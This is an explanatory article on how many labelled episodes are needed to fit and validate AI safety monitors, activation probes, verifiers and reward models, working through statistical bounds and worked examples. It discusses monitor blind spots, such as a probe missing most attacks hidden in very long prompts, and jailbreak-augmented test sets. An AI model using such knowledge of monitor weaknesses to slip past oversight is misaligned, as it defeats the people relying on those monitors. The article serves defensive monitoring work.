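# How much data it takes to fit AI safety monitors and reward models

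## What is fitted, what counts as an episode, and what "enough" means

A safety monitor is a program that examines what an AI system does and raises an alarm when the behaviour looks dangerous. A reward model is a program that scores the outputs of an AI system, usually a large language model, so that developers can train the system to produce higher-scoring outputs. Both contain parameters, numbers that developers adjust, or fit, until the program's results match the labels on past cases as closely as possible. Labelling takes expert time, and the dangerous cases that are most useful for fitting a monitor are rare, so a shortage of labelled cases can limit how good a monitor gets. Statisticians call the number of cases needed to reach a stated accuracy the sample complexity.

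The natural unit for counting cases is the episode, which is one complete run of the monitored system or one complete conversation with it. Each episode counts as one example, however many steps it has.

### From one threshold to a whole network

The smallest monitors have a single fitted number. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) took safety scores from an existing model, one per step, and raised an alarm at the first step whose score fell below a threshold. They fitted only the threshold. A monitor that combines K signals in a weighted sum has K weights and an offset to fit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a combination of this general kind at Anthropic, which pairs a low-compute classifier that reads the model's internal state with a separate language model that reads the text, because the two seem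 to pick up different evidence.

The classifier in that pair that takes less compute is an activation probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those activations as input. Fitting it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The simplest design tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, multiplies each token's activations by a list of weights, averages the results over the prompt and adds an offset. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit the offset and one weight for each entry in the activation list. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the same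 general form on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to detect conversations in which much is at stake for someone. Some of its designs have further parameters that set how much each token counts.

A verifier judges whether a chain of reasoning steps is correct and, if not, where it first fails. Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics experiment used scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model with roughly seven billion parameters that gives a probability of correctness for each step of a solution. It is a process reward model (PRM), which learns from a separate label on every step (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

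The ordinary reward model is also a whole language model. Lambert describes the usual construction: developers add a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into a single score, then train on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. Fitting normally rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. If answers i and j have rewards r_i and r_j, then

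P(judge prefers i to j) = σ(r_i − r_j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))).

Each example for a reward model is a pair of answers, so the number of comparisons is not the same as the number of episodes. The model scores each answer, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a judge prefers one to the other. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the probability that the judge prefers A is σ(1.0), or about 0.73, where σ is the logistic function. Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same probability, so a comparison provides information about the gap between two scores but not about their absolute level.

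### Why 50 steps are not 50 examples

A hypothetical coding agent takes 50 steps in every episode, and one episode in 1,000 is harmful. After each step, a verifier gives a suspicion score, and a monitor combines the 50 scores into one decision about whether to raise an alarm. A log of 10,000 episodes contains 500,000 step scores but only 10,000 examples for fitting the monitor, because each example is a whole episode.

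The steps provide at most 10,000 independent examples. Steps in one episode share a task, a codebase and whatever plan the agent is following, so a high score at step 20 makes a high score at step 21 likely. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2025) warns that a verifier's scores along an agent's run are generally not independent samples from a fixed distribution. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with a formula. If any two steps in an episode have correlation ρ, then m steps carry as much information about an average score as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent steps. With ρ = 0.5, the agent's 50 steps carry about as much information as two independent steps.

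Labels are even scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues attach one label to each whole exchange between user and assistant, however long it is. Developers can copy the label of a 50-step episode onto every step, and Lambert describes outcome reward models that train on such copies at each token, but the copies don't show which step did the harm. Labelling each step separately does show this, but the steps in an episode still come from one task and one run, so a developer with a hundred labelled steps from two episodes still doesn't know what a third will look like.

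Confusing steps with episodes also makes error rates misleading. Suppose each harmless episode has 50 steps, and a harmless step crosses the alarm threshold 1% of the time. If steps were independent, 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of harmless episodes would set off an alarm. If all the steps in an episode always crossed the threshold together, only 1% would. Developers can't calculate the episode rate from the step rate alone, so they have to measure alarms on whole episodes.

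Even whole episodes can be near-copies. Kramár and colleagues built one of their test sets by applying a list of known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) to every harmful prompt in another test set. Twenty jailbroken versions of one prompt are a good test of how well a monitor handles jailbreaks, but they are closer to twenty steps of one episode than to twenty different harmful prompts.

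### Harmful episodes run out first

If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, a random log of 10,000 episodes contains 10 harmful ones on average, and between 5 and 16 in about 94% of such logs. A developer who wants to expect 100 harmful episodes has to collect 100,000 episodes and have them all labelled. Labelling only the episodes that an existing monitor flagged takes less work, but it leaves out the harmful episodes that the monitor missed.

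Harmful episodes may be rarer than one in 1,000. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. A monitor can miss harmful episodes and flag harmless ones, but a developer could still read a very large log of this traffic and find almost nothing to learn from. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, notes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts developers most want to monitor, and that developers therefore usually ask a language model to write them.

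How scarce bad episodes are depends on the system. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the bad episodes were wrong solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct only 26%, so 1,000 solutions would contain about 100 failures from Claude and 740 from Mistral. When Schirmer and colleagues calibrated for missed failures, the sample size in their formula counted only the failures. The total number of episodes, good and bad, is therefore a poor guide to how precisely the miss rate can be estimated.

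### Loss, error rates and tolerances

Loss measures how badly a monitor or reward model did on one example. For an alarm, the loss is usually 0 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, so it is bounded, meaning it stays within a fixed range. For a reward model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the judge chose. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. This loss has no upper limit. A model that scored the rejected answer 10 points higher would have a loss of about 10 on that comparison.

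Average loss is the mean over the episodes a developer has. Expected loss is the mean over the source that produced them, including episodes that have not happened yet. Developers care about expected loss but can compute only average loss. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

A monitor has two error rates that are best kept separate. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful episodes it fails to flag. Lowering the threshold for suspicion reduces misses but adds false alarms. When harm is rare, even a false alarm rate that sounds small can produce more alarms than reviewers can handle. If the example agent's monitor misses nothing and has a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones in 10,000 episodes, so about ten in eleven alarms are wrong. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues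 weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose their thresholds.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a scorer without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful episode scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful episodes have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful episode scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of episodes that are harmful. When harm is rare, a scorer with a high AUROC can therefore still produce mostly false alarms at any threshold that catches much of the harm.

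Defining "enough" data requires two tolerances. The first, ε, is the largest error that developers will accept. The second, δ, is the largest probability they will accept that an unlucky sample leads to an error above ε. So n episodes are enough if the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those episodes. Luck matters a great deal when harmful episodes are few. A monitor that misses 20% of harmful episodes on average will catch all ten in a sample of ten with probability 0.8^10, about 11%, so roughly one developer in nine would see no misses. With 50 harmful episodes, that probability falls to about 1 in 70,000.

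Researchers use ε for different errors, which makes their sample sizes easy to misread. Schirmer and colleagues use it for the maximum false alarm rate. In much of learning theory, it is the maximum generalisation gap, which is the difference between a monitor's error on the episodes used to fit it and its error on new ones. A monitor can have a tiny gap and still perform badly on both.

### The three jobs of labelled data

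Developers use labelled episodes to fit the scorer, set the alarm threshold and measure the finished monitor's error rates. Using the same episodes for all three is unsafe because the measured error rates can be far too low. If the example monitor compares a weighted sum of its 50 step scores with a cut-off, it has 51 fitted numbers. If developers then label 51 past episodes by tossing a coin, some choice of weights and cut-off will reproduce all 51 labels, unless the scores line up in some special way. The monitor's error rate would be zero on those episodes but 50% on new episodes labelled the same way.

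The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a family of yes/no rules is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. It is 51 for this weighted sum and 1 for a threshold on a single suspicion score. Pseudo-dimension is the corresponding measure for functions with real-valued outputs. Both measure flexibility, and more flexible families can more easily fit accidental patterns in the training data.

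Milder versions of the coin-toss problem affect real monitors. Fitting pushes down the scores of the harmless episodes in the training data, so new harmless episodes tend to score a little higher. A threshold set just above the training scores will therefore produce more false alarms than planned. To avoid this, developers keep some labelled episodes out of training and use them only to set the threshold. These episodes are called the calibration set. Choosing a threshold also fits chance features of the calibration set, though far fewer than fitting thousands of weights does, so measurements on that set still overstate how well the monitor performs.

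Kramár and colleagues fitted each probe on training prompts, chose its threshold on validation prompts and measured its errors on test prompts, with no prompt in more than one group. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe that did best on the validation prompts. The probe that did best on the test prompts was often much better than the one they kept. If they had chosen by test results, they would have published a lower error, and some of the improvement would have been luck, though perhaps not all, since they think a better mix of validation prompts might have led them to better probes.

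When harm is rare, using separate episodes for fitting, setting the threshold and measurement leaves few harmful ones for each. The 10 harmful episodes in the example log might be split into 3 for fitting, 3 for the threshold and 4 for measurement. With four harmful episodes, the measured miss rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. One way to partly avoid this problem is to take a scorer that somebody else has already fitted, as Schirmer and colleagues did with the Qwen verifier, and use local labels for the threshold and the measurement. Another is cross-validation, which rotates the episodes through fitting and measurement so that no version of the monitor scores an episode it was fitted on.

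### What bounds, learning curves and deployments can show

A mathematical bound gives a number of episodes that is enough for a chosen ε and δ if its assumptions hold, but fewer may also be enough. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents by estimating how likely an agent is to move from one simplified state to another. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stronger of its formal guarantees required an impractically large sample in one of its two test domains, although the monitor worked with far less data in experiments. The guarantees also don't cover errors that arise when the simplified states omit something important, and collecting more episodes doesn't fix those errors.

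A learning curve shows where extra data stopped helping for a particular concept, probe and group of evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations, with eight random draws at each size, and measured AUROC on separate evaluation sets. In these experiments, the size at which improvement stopped differed severalfold between concepts, so an amount that was enough for one concept is not guaranteed to be enough for another.

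Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, trained their simplest linear probe only on short prompts. They found that it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Such a change between the source of past episodes and the source of new ones is called distribution shift, and it can't be detected from the number of training examples. False alarms are also easier to measure on live traffic than misses. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which they could learn by counting flags. To measure the miss rate on the same traffic, someone would have to find the harmful exchanges among the other 99.95%.

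## Bounds on how many episodes a tuned monitor needs

Developers often tune a monitor by trying many settings on labelled past episodes and keeping the one with the lowest average loss. A setting is one complete choice of the fitted numbers, such as an alarm threshold or a list of weights. The chosen setting's average loss is usually lower than its expected loss, because it was chosen partly by luck. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020), a survey by the computer scientist Maria-Florina Balcan, warns that a complex enough family of algorithms can even memorise the answers to its training cases. Learning theory gives sample sizes large enough that the gap between average and expected loss is unlikely to exceed a chosen amount. These sample sizes assume only that the episodes are independent and come from the same source as the new ones.

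### From one setting to a thousand

Suppose developers pick one setting before they look at any episodes, and its loss on each episode lies between 0 and 1. If its expected loss is μ, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average loss over n episodes will be far from μ:

P(|average loss − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The proof uses the fact that, for a single loss X between 0 and 1 and any number s, the expected value of e^(s(X − μ)) is at most e^(s²/8). Because the episodes are independent, these expected values multiply, so e raised to s times the sum of all n deviations has an expected value of at most e^(ns²/8). If s is positive and the average loss exceeds μ by ε or more, that exponential is at least e^(snε). A positive quantity with mean a reaches b with probability at most a/b, so the average loss is this high with probability at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). Setting s = 4ε minimizes this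 bound, giving e^(−2nε²). The same bound holds for an average that is too low by ε or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Developers who compare K settings need all K averages to be accurate, since a single badly wrong one could win. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule that statisticians call the union bound. So the probability that any of the K averages is off by ε or more is at most 2Ke^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

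n ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln(2K/δ).

For 1,000 settings and δ = 0.05, this comes to 2,120 episodes at ε = 0.05 and 52,984 at ε = 0.01, because dividing ε by five multiplies the requirement by 25. The number of settings, K, has a much smaller effect because it appears only inside a logarithm. Trying a million settings instead of a thousand raises the requirement at ε = 0.05 from 2,120 to 3,501.

With that many episodes, the winner's expected loss is within 2ε of the best setting's. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the best of the 1,000 settings has an expected loss of 0.10. Its average loss on the past episodes is then at most 0.15. The winner has the lowest average, so its average is also at most 0.15, and its expected loss is at most 0.05 higher, or 0.20. The gap can reach 2ε because the best setting may look up to ε worse than it is, and the winner may look up to ε better.

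The number of episodes needed depends on which loss the developers put into the formula. For the coding agent in the earlier example, one episode in 1,000 is harmful, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 0.1% over all episodes. Knowing the overall error rate to within one percentage point therefore doesn't show whether a monitor catches harmful episodes. The developers have to apply the formula to the miss rate, with n counting only harmful episodes. Choosing among 1,000 settings with every miss rate accurate to within 5 points takes 2,120 harmful episodes, or about 2.1 million random ones. The same accuracy for false alarm rates takes 2,120 harmless episodes, and a log of 10,000 random episodes contains more than enough.

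### When one setting makes no mistakes

Developers need far fewer episodes if one of the candidate settings is never wrong, because they can then discard any setting that makes even one mistake. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for verifiers trained on chains of reasoning in which the first faulty step is marked. A verdict counts as correct only if the verifier accepts every step of a sound chain or, on a faulty chain, accepts every step before the first error and rejects the step that contains it.

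The proof takes a few lines. A verifier that is wrong on at least a share ε of new chains has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n of making no mistake on n independent chains, and (1 − ε)^n is at most e^(−εn). If the class contains K verifiers, the probability that any bad one gets through without a mistake is at most Ke^(−εn). This is no more than δ when

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ)).

For 1,000 verifiers, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 991 chains, compared with 52,984 from the general formula. Developers can keep any verifier that made no mistakes on those chains.

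The requirement grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because a perfect record is much easier to tell from a slightly imperfect one than two imperfect records are from each other. A verifier with an error rate of 1% makes about ten mistakes in 991 chains on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 21,000. Two verifiers with error rates of 10% and 11% make about 99 and 109 mistakes on average, but chance alone typically moves each count by nine or ten, so the worse verifier often makes fewer mistakes. In general, a measured error rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and shrinking that to ε takes p(1 − p)/ε² episodes. This number grows like 1/ε² when p is close to a half, but it is roughly 1/ε when p is about as small as ε.

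Learning theorists call the case with a perfect candidate "realisable" and the general case "agnostic". The table gives sample sizes for both, with δ = 0.05. In the agnostic columns, ε is the largest difference between average and expected loss across all settings. In the realisable columns, ε is the error rate of the chosen setting.

| Settings tried (K) | Agnostic, ε = 0.05 | Agnostic, ε = 0.01 | Realisable, ε = 0.05 | Realisable, ε = 0.01 |
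|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 18,445 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 52,984 | 199 | 991 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 87,522 | 337 | 1,682 |

Safety monitors rarely fit the realisable case. Human labellers disagree, and a harmful episode can have the same scores as a harmless one, so that no setting classifies both correctly. A single wrong label is enough to rule out the perfect setting, if there is one. Developers could hope for the realisable figures if the labels were clean and the kind of harm were easy to recognise.

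### Settings on a continuous scale

A threshold can take any value on a scale, so K is infinite and the formula for K settings no longer gives a finite bound. But an alarm can produce only a limited number of patterns of verdicts on n episodes, and two settings with the same pattern have the same average loss on those episodes. By Sauer's lemma, a family of settings with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns once n is at least d, where e is about 2.718. When n is much larger than d, this is far fewer than the 2^n possible patterns. Since the patterns depend on which episodes are sampled, the standard proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size and counts patterns on both samples together.

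A monitor that raises an alarm if any step's suspicion score exceeds a threshold flags an episode exactly when its highest score exceeds that threshold. If episode A's highest score is lower than episode B's, every threshold that flags A also flags B. Varying the threshold therefore can't label two episodes in all four possible ways, so the family of such monitors has VC dimension 1, whether an episode has 50 steps or 50,000. Schirmer and colleagues' rule uses the lowest safety score instead of the highest suspicion score, and has dimension 1 for the same reason. A separate threshold for each of 50 steps would raise the dimension to 50.

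Tuning a single threshold takes no more episodes than picking it in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality has the same right-hand side as Hoeffding's but covers every threshold at once, so 738 harmless episodes are enough to measure the false alarm rate at all thresholds to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Verifiers are a harder case because they give a separate verdict after each step. A sample of n chains with up to T steps each contains at most nT verdicts, and a class with VC dimension d can produce at most (enT/d)^d patterns of them. Whether the verifier is right about a whole chain depends only on these verdicts, so there are no more patterns of mistakes than patterns of verdicts. From this, Balcan and colleagues derive a requirement of order (1/ε)(d ln T + ln(1/δ)) chains, again assuming that the class contains a perfect verifier and that new chains come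 from the same source. The second assumption may fail once a model revises its reasoning in response to the verdicts. The requirement grows slowly with chain length, since going from 50 steps to 5,000 multiplies ln T by only about 2.2.

For a verifier that applies one threshold to an existing step score, even the logarithm is unnecessary. On any chain, the thresholds that locate the first error correctly form a single interval. The intervals for n chains have at most 2n endpoints, so they produce at most 2n + 1 patterns of right and wrong verdicts. Shattering three chains would require eight patterns, but at most seven are possible, so the family of mistakes has a VC dimension of at most 2 for any T.

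For losses that can take values other than 0 and 1, pseudo-dimension replaces VC dimension. It is the largest number of episodes that can each be given a target value so that, for every combination of "above target" and "below target", some setting produces losses that match. *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (Sharma, 2025) states the classical theorem that, for losses between 0 and 1, a sample of order (1/ε²)(pseudo-dimension + ln(1/δ)) is enough to make the average loss of every setting accurate to within ε at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ. Wider ranges require more episodes. The theorem leaves the constant factor unspecified, so it shows how the requirement grows but doesn't give an exact number of episodes.

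The hard part is usually finding the dimension. Data-driven algorithm design, a field that tunes an algorithm's parameters on past problem instances, has a general method for this. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, applied it to algorithms for aligning biological sequences and solving integer programs, some of which have over a hundred parameters, but the method also works if the algorithm is a monitor and the instances are episodes. The difficulty is that a tiny change in a parameter can change the result abruptly. Their method holds one instance fixed and asks how performance varies with the parameters. Often a limited number of boundaries, k, divide the space of parameters into regions, and performance is simple inside each region, for example constant. The gap between average and expected performance, on a scale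 from 0 to 1, is then at most of order

√((P + V ln k + ln(1/δ))/n),

apart from logarithmic factors, where P measures the complexity of the functions inside the regions and V the complexity of the boundaries. The guarantee applies however developers do the tuning, including by hand, and the dimension behind it is the smallest possible in the worst case, again apart from logarithmic factors.

The abrupt changes matter little in the following example. Suppose a monitor keeps a running total of step scores, positive for suspicious steps and negative for reassuring ones. Before adding each new score, it multiplies the old total by a decay factor λ between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if the total ever exceeds a fixed cut-off, and λ is the only number to tune. After step t, the total is a polynomial in λ of degree at most t − 1, so it crosses the cut-off at no more than t − 1 values of λ. Over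 50 steps, the verdict on one episode can therefore change at no more than 1,225 values. If each crossing counts as its own piece, n episodes divide the range of λ into at most 2,450n + 1 pieces. Labelling n episodes in every possible way takes at least 2^n pieces. For n = 16, that is 65,536 pieces, but there are at most 39,201, so the VC dimension is at most 15. Sharma uses the general version of this argument, which shows that the pseudo-dimension is of order log N if, for any instance, a single parameter's range splits into at most N pieces on which performance is constant.

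Some parameters affect the loss only by changing the result of another fitting procedure. In ridge regression, for example, developers choose how heavily to penalise large weights, and this penalty affects the validation loss only by changing which weights the procedure finds. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, bound the pseudo-dimension when developers tune several such parameters together. Previous bounds either covered one parameter or were looser. They describe the shape of the training objective by the number of pieces, the number of boundaries and the degree of the polynomials. They show that their bound has the right dependence on two of these quantities and nearly the right dependence on the third, so there is little room to tighten this kind of bound for this kind of tuning.

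Each example in that theorem is an entire problem with its own training and validation data. For a developer who wanted one penalty that works for probes on many concepts, the sample size would be the number of past concepts, regardless of how many episodes each had. In Sharma's bounds for tuning a learning rate, the sample size is likewise the number of past training tasks. Neither result reduces the number of episodes that a single probe needs.

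### Why counting parameters fails for large networks

A computer stores each of a network's parameters with a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible settings is finite and the formula for K settings applies. A verifier with seven billion parameters at 16 bits each has 2^(112 billion) settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 78 billion. At ε = 0.05, the formula requires about 16 trillion episodes. With 10,000 episodes, it gives a bound of nearly 2,000 on the gap between average and expected loss. Researchers call this bound vacuous because neither loss can be more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

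By this formula, even an activation probe with 8,000 weights, at 16 bits per weight, would need about 17.7 million episodes. But Checkervarty's learning curves showed that extra data stopped helping in experiments with at most 590 conversations per probe. The formula is so far off because it has to hold for any source of episodes and any labels, including labels decided by tossing a coin, and because it gives equal weight to every setting that training could have reached. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family can match random labels, have the same weakness for modern language models. Both grow with the number of parameters.

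Separate data solves much of this problem. When Kramár and colleagues used validation prompts to choose among 100 trained versions of a probe design, K was 100, however many weights each probe had. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a team that did the same with independent episodes would need 1,659 harmless ones to estimate the false alarm rates of all 100 probes to within 5 percentage points at every threshold. Developers could then tell which of the probes, if any, are good.

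Compression bounds allow developers to use the same episodes for training and for the guarantee. The union bound doesn't have to treat all settings equally. Before seeing any data, developers can give each setting h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that setting a failure probability of δP(h). Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the expected loss of h can exceed its average:

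gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Equal weights of 1/K give the earlier formula, apart from a factor of 2, because this version covers only one direction of error. If settings with shorter descriptions get larger weights, ln(1/P(h)) is about C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a setting that takes C bits to write down. A monitor describable in 100 bits then needs about 16,300 episodes at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, even if training searched through billions of parameters to find it. Bounds of this type are called PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". More general versions cover a random choice among settings and replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the probabilities of different settings from their original weights.

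### Two bounds from 2026 for language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Zhu and colleagues computed compression bounds for models trained in this way. Their data has two layers of chance. Developers have only m prompts from the source, and for each prompt they see only n of the answers that the model might give (each attempt is a rollout). To deal with the second layer, Zhu and colleagues treated the random numbers used in generating text as extra data drawn in advance, so that each answer follows exactly from the prompt, the random numbers and the weights. For rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the expected reward falls short of the average by at most

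(1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m)),

where C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model's weights. The 1 covers error from having few prompts, and the 1/√n covers error from having few rollouts. Going from one rollout per prompt to 64 reduces the factor in front from 2 to 1.125, and no number of rollouts gets it below 1. Further improvement requires more prompts or a smaller C. The same is true of a monitor's data: running the monitored agent repeatedly on the same task gives a better picture of that task and says little about others.

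To make C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher model without regard to size. They then trained a student, based on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate the teacher by adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. They did this in four domains, using 456,285 mathematics problems, 504,885 programming tasks, 438,908 general-knowledge questions and 2,544,390 requests to write database queries. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracies were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracies and 9 to 51 points above those of the model before training. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance. When the researchers instead adjusted the same model's weights with a standard method, the larger update made the bounds vacuous at every level of rounding.

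This is convincing evidence that compression can give meaningful guarantees for a large network, but Zhu and colleagues bounded how often a language model's answers pass an automatic check, not the error of a monitor or a reward model. Like the other bounds, theirs applies only to new prompts from the same source. The database queries came from 16,583 databases, with about 153 queries each on average, so the guarantee probably covers new questions about those databases and may not extend to a database the student has never seen.

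Dataset size matters even more for anyone hoping to copy the method. In the three smaller domains, limited prompts accounted for 7 to 8 points of the penalty. According to the formula, that corresponds to an update of roughly 7,000 bits, or a little under a kilobyte. With an update of that size and only 10,000 labelled episodes, the penalty would be about 50 points, so a monitor with a measured accuracy of 90% would have a guaranteed accuracy of about 40%. Reducing the penalty to 5 points would take around a million episodes.

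Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, address something closer to monitoring: process reward models that learn from step labels produced by formal verification tools, which are programs that check logic and proofs mechanically. They bound the expected error on new kinds of reasoning by the training error plus

w + D + 2DL + √((KL + ln(4√m/δ))/(2m)) + 2R.

Here w is the share of labels that the tools get wrong, D is a distance between the training steps and the new steps, L measures how sharply the model's output changes with its input, m is the number of labelled steps and R is the Rademacher complexity. Only the last two terms can shrink as developers collect more data. If 2% of the labels are wrong and D is 0.05, the bound on the gap stays above 7 points however much training data there is. This setup is sensible because more labels of the same kind can't correct errors in the labels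 or cover unfamiliar kinds of reasoning.

The numerical evidence is not convincing. Rahman and Alsharari report a process reward model with an average step-level accuracy of 78.6% and say that their bound corresponds to 76.3%. An accuracy of 78.6% means an error of 21.4%, but the row with that accuracy in their analysis of D lists an error of 8.2% and a bound of 16.8%. If accuracy and error refer to the same test, the true error is 21.4%, which is above the bound. D also rises from 0.05 to 0.30 in this analysis, which should add at least 0.25 to the bound, but the reported bound rises by only 0.084. They give neither the KL divergence nor the original weights, so readers cannot recalculate the figures.

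The bound's derivation also treats steps from the same chain of reasoning as independent examples, which they are not. It adds Rademacher complexity back into a PAC-Bayes bound, and for an eight-billion-parameter network like the paper's, that term alone could make the bound vacuous. The paper's sample-size formula is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how many steps to label.

### Tuning again on the same episodes

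In the union bound, K counts settings that developers could have listed before seeing any results. In practice, they test a monitor, change it based on the results and test it again on the same episodes. After ten rounds they have tried ten settings, but K = 10 is too small, because the episodes influenced which ten they tried. With different results in the first round, they would have tried something else in the second. K has to count every setting they could have ended up testing.

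The number of possible settings depends on what the developers learn in each round. If they see only "pass" or "fail", the first round tests one setting, the second tests one of two, the third one of four, and so on, for a total of 1,023 possible settings over ten rounds. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires 2,124 episodes, compared with 1,199 for ten settings listed in advance. If they see the exact number of mistakes each round, many more settings are possible, and the formula requires about 18,400 episodes. If they see which episodes the monitor got wrong, each round has up to 2^n possible results, so ln K grows in proportion to n and no number of episodes satisfies the formula.

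These figures are worst cases, since most developers don't react to every detail of a result. Reading the missed episodes is often the best way to find out what a monitor lacks. But once developers have read them, the bound no longer limits overfitting to the quirks of those episodes, and the number of settings in the experiment log doesn't show how much overfitting has occurred.

New episodes restore the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues estimated each finished student's average reward from 4,096 prompts, which they drew at random from the training prompts after fixing the student. This added about 2.2 points to the penalty, regardless of the model's size or how they had trained it. They also prove that the compression term disappears when they test a finished model on a labelled set that had no part in choosing it. For a monitor, that means a final test with K = 1, which takes 738 new episodes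 for an accuracy of 5 points. If the test measures the miss rate, all 738 must be harmful, which for the example agent requires about 738,000 new runs. If the developers change the monitor in response to what they find, they need another 738,000.

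## How a bounded loss changes the number of episodes

The sample sizes so far assume that the loss on one episode lies between 0 and 1. This suits error rates, but developers may instead want to weight each mistake by the harm it does, and a missed attack can do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm. The number of episodes they need then depends heavily on how wide the range of possible losses is.

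### Why a wider range needs more episodes

Hoeffding's inequality also covers losses between 0 and B. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states this version, which divides the exponent by the square of the range:

P(|average loss − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²/B²).

For K settings at once, the same steps as before lead to

n ≥ (B²/(2ε²)) ln(2K/δ).

With 1,000 settings, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,120 episodes if B is 1 and 211,933 if B is 10. A range ten times wider needs 100 times as many episodes for the same absolute error. Only the width of the range matters, so a loss between 100 and 101 needs the same number of episodes as one between 0 and 1.

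Dividing every loss by ten brings the range back to 1 but doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. An error of 0.05 on the old scale becomes 0.005 on the new one, and the formula with B = 1 and ε = 0.005 again gives 211,933 episodes. The number depends on the ratio B/ε, which rescaling doesn't change. To need fewer episodes, developers have to accept a larger error relative to the range or change the loss itself, for example by treating every cost above 10 as 10.

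### A catastrophe that 1,000 episodes usually miss

Suppose a monitor lets through a catastrophe in one episode in 10,000, and the loss is 10,000 for each catastrophe and 0 for every other episode. The expected loss is then 1 per episode. A sample of 1,000 past episodes has a probability of 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, of containing no catastrophe. Its average loss is 0 in that case and at least 10 otherwise, so no sample of that size can give an average near the true value of 1. Developers need 29,956 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

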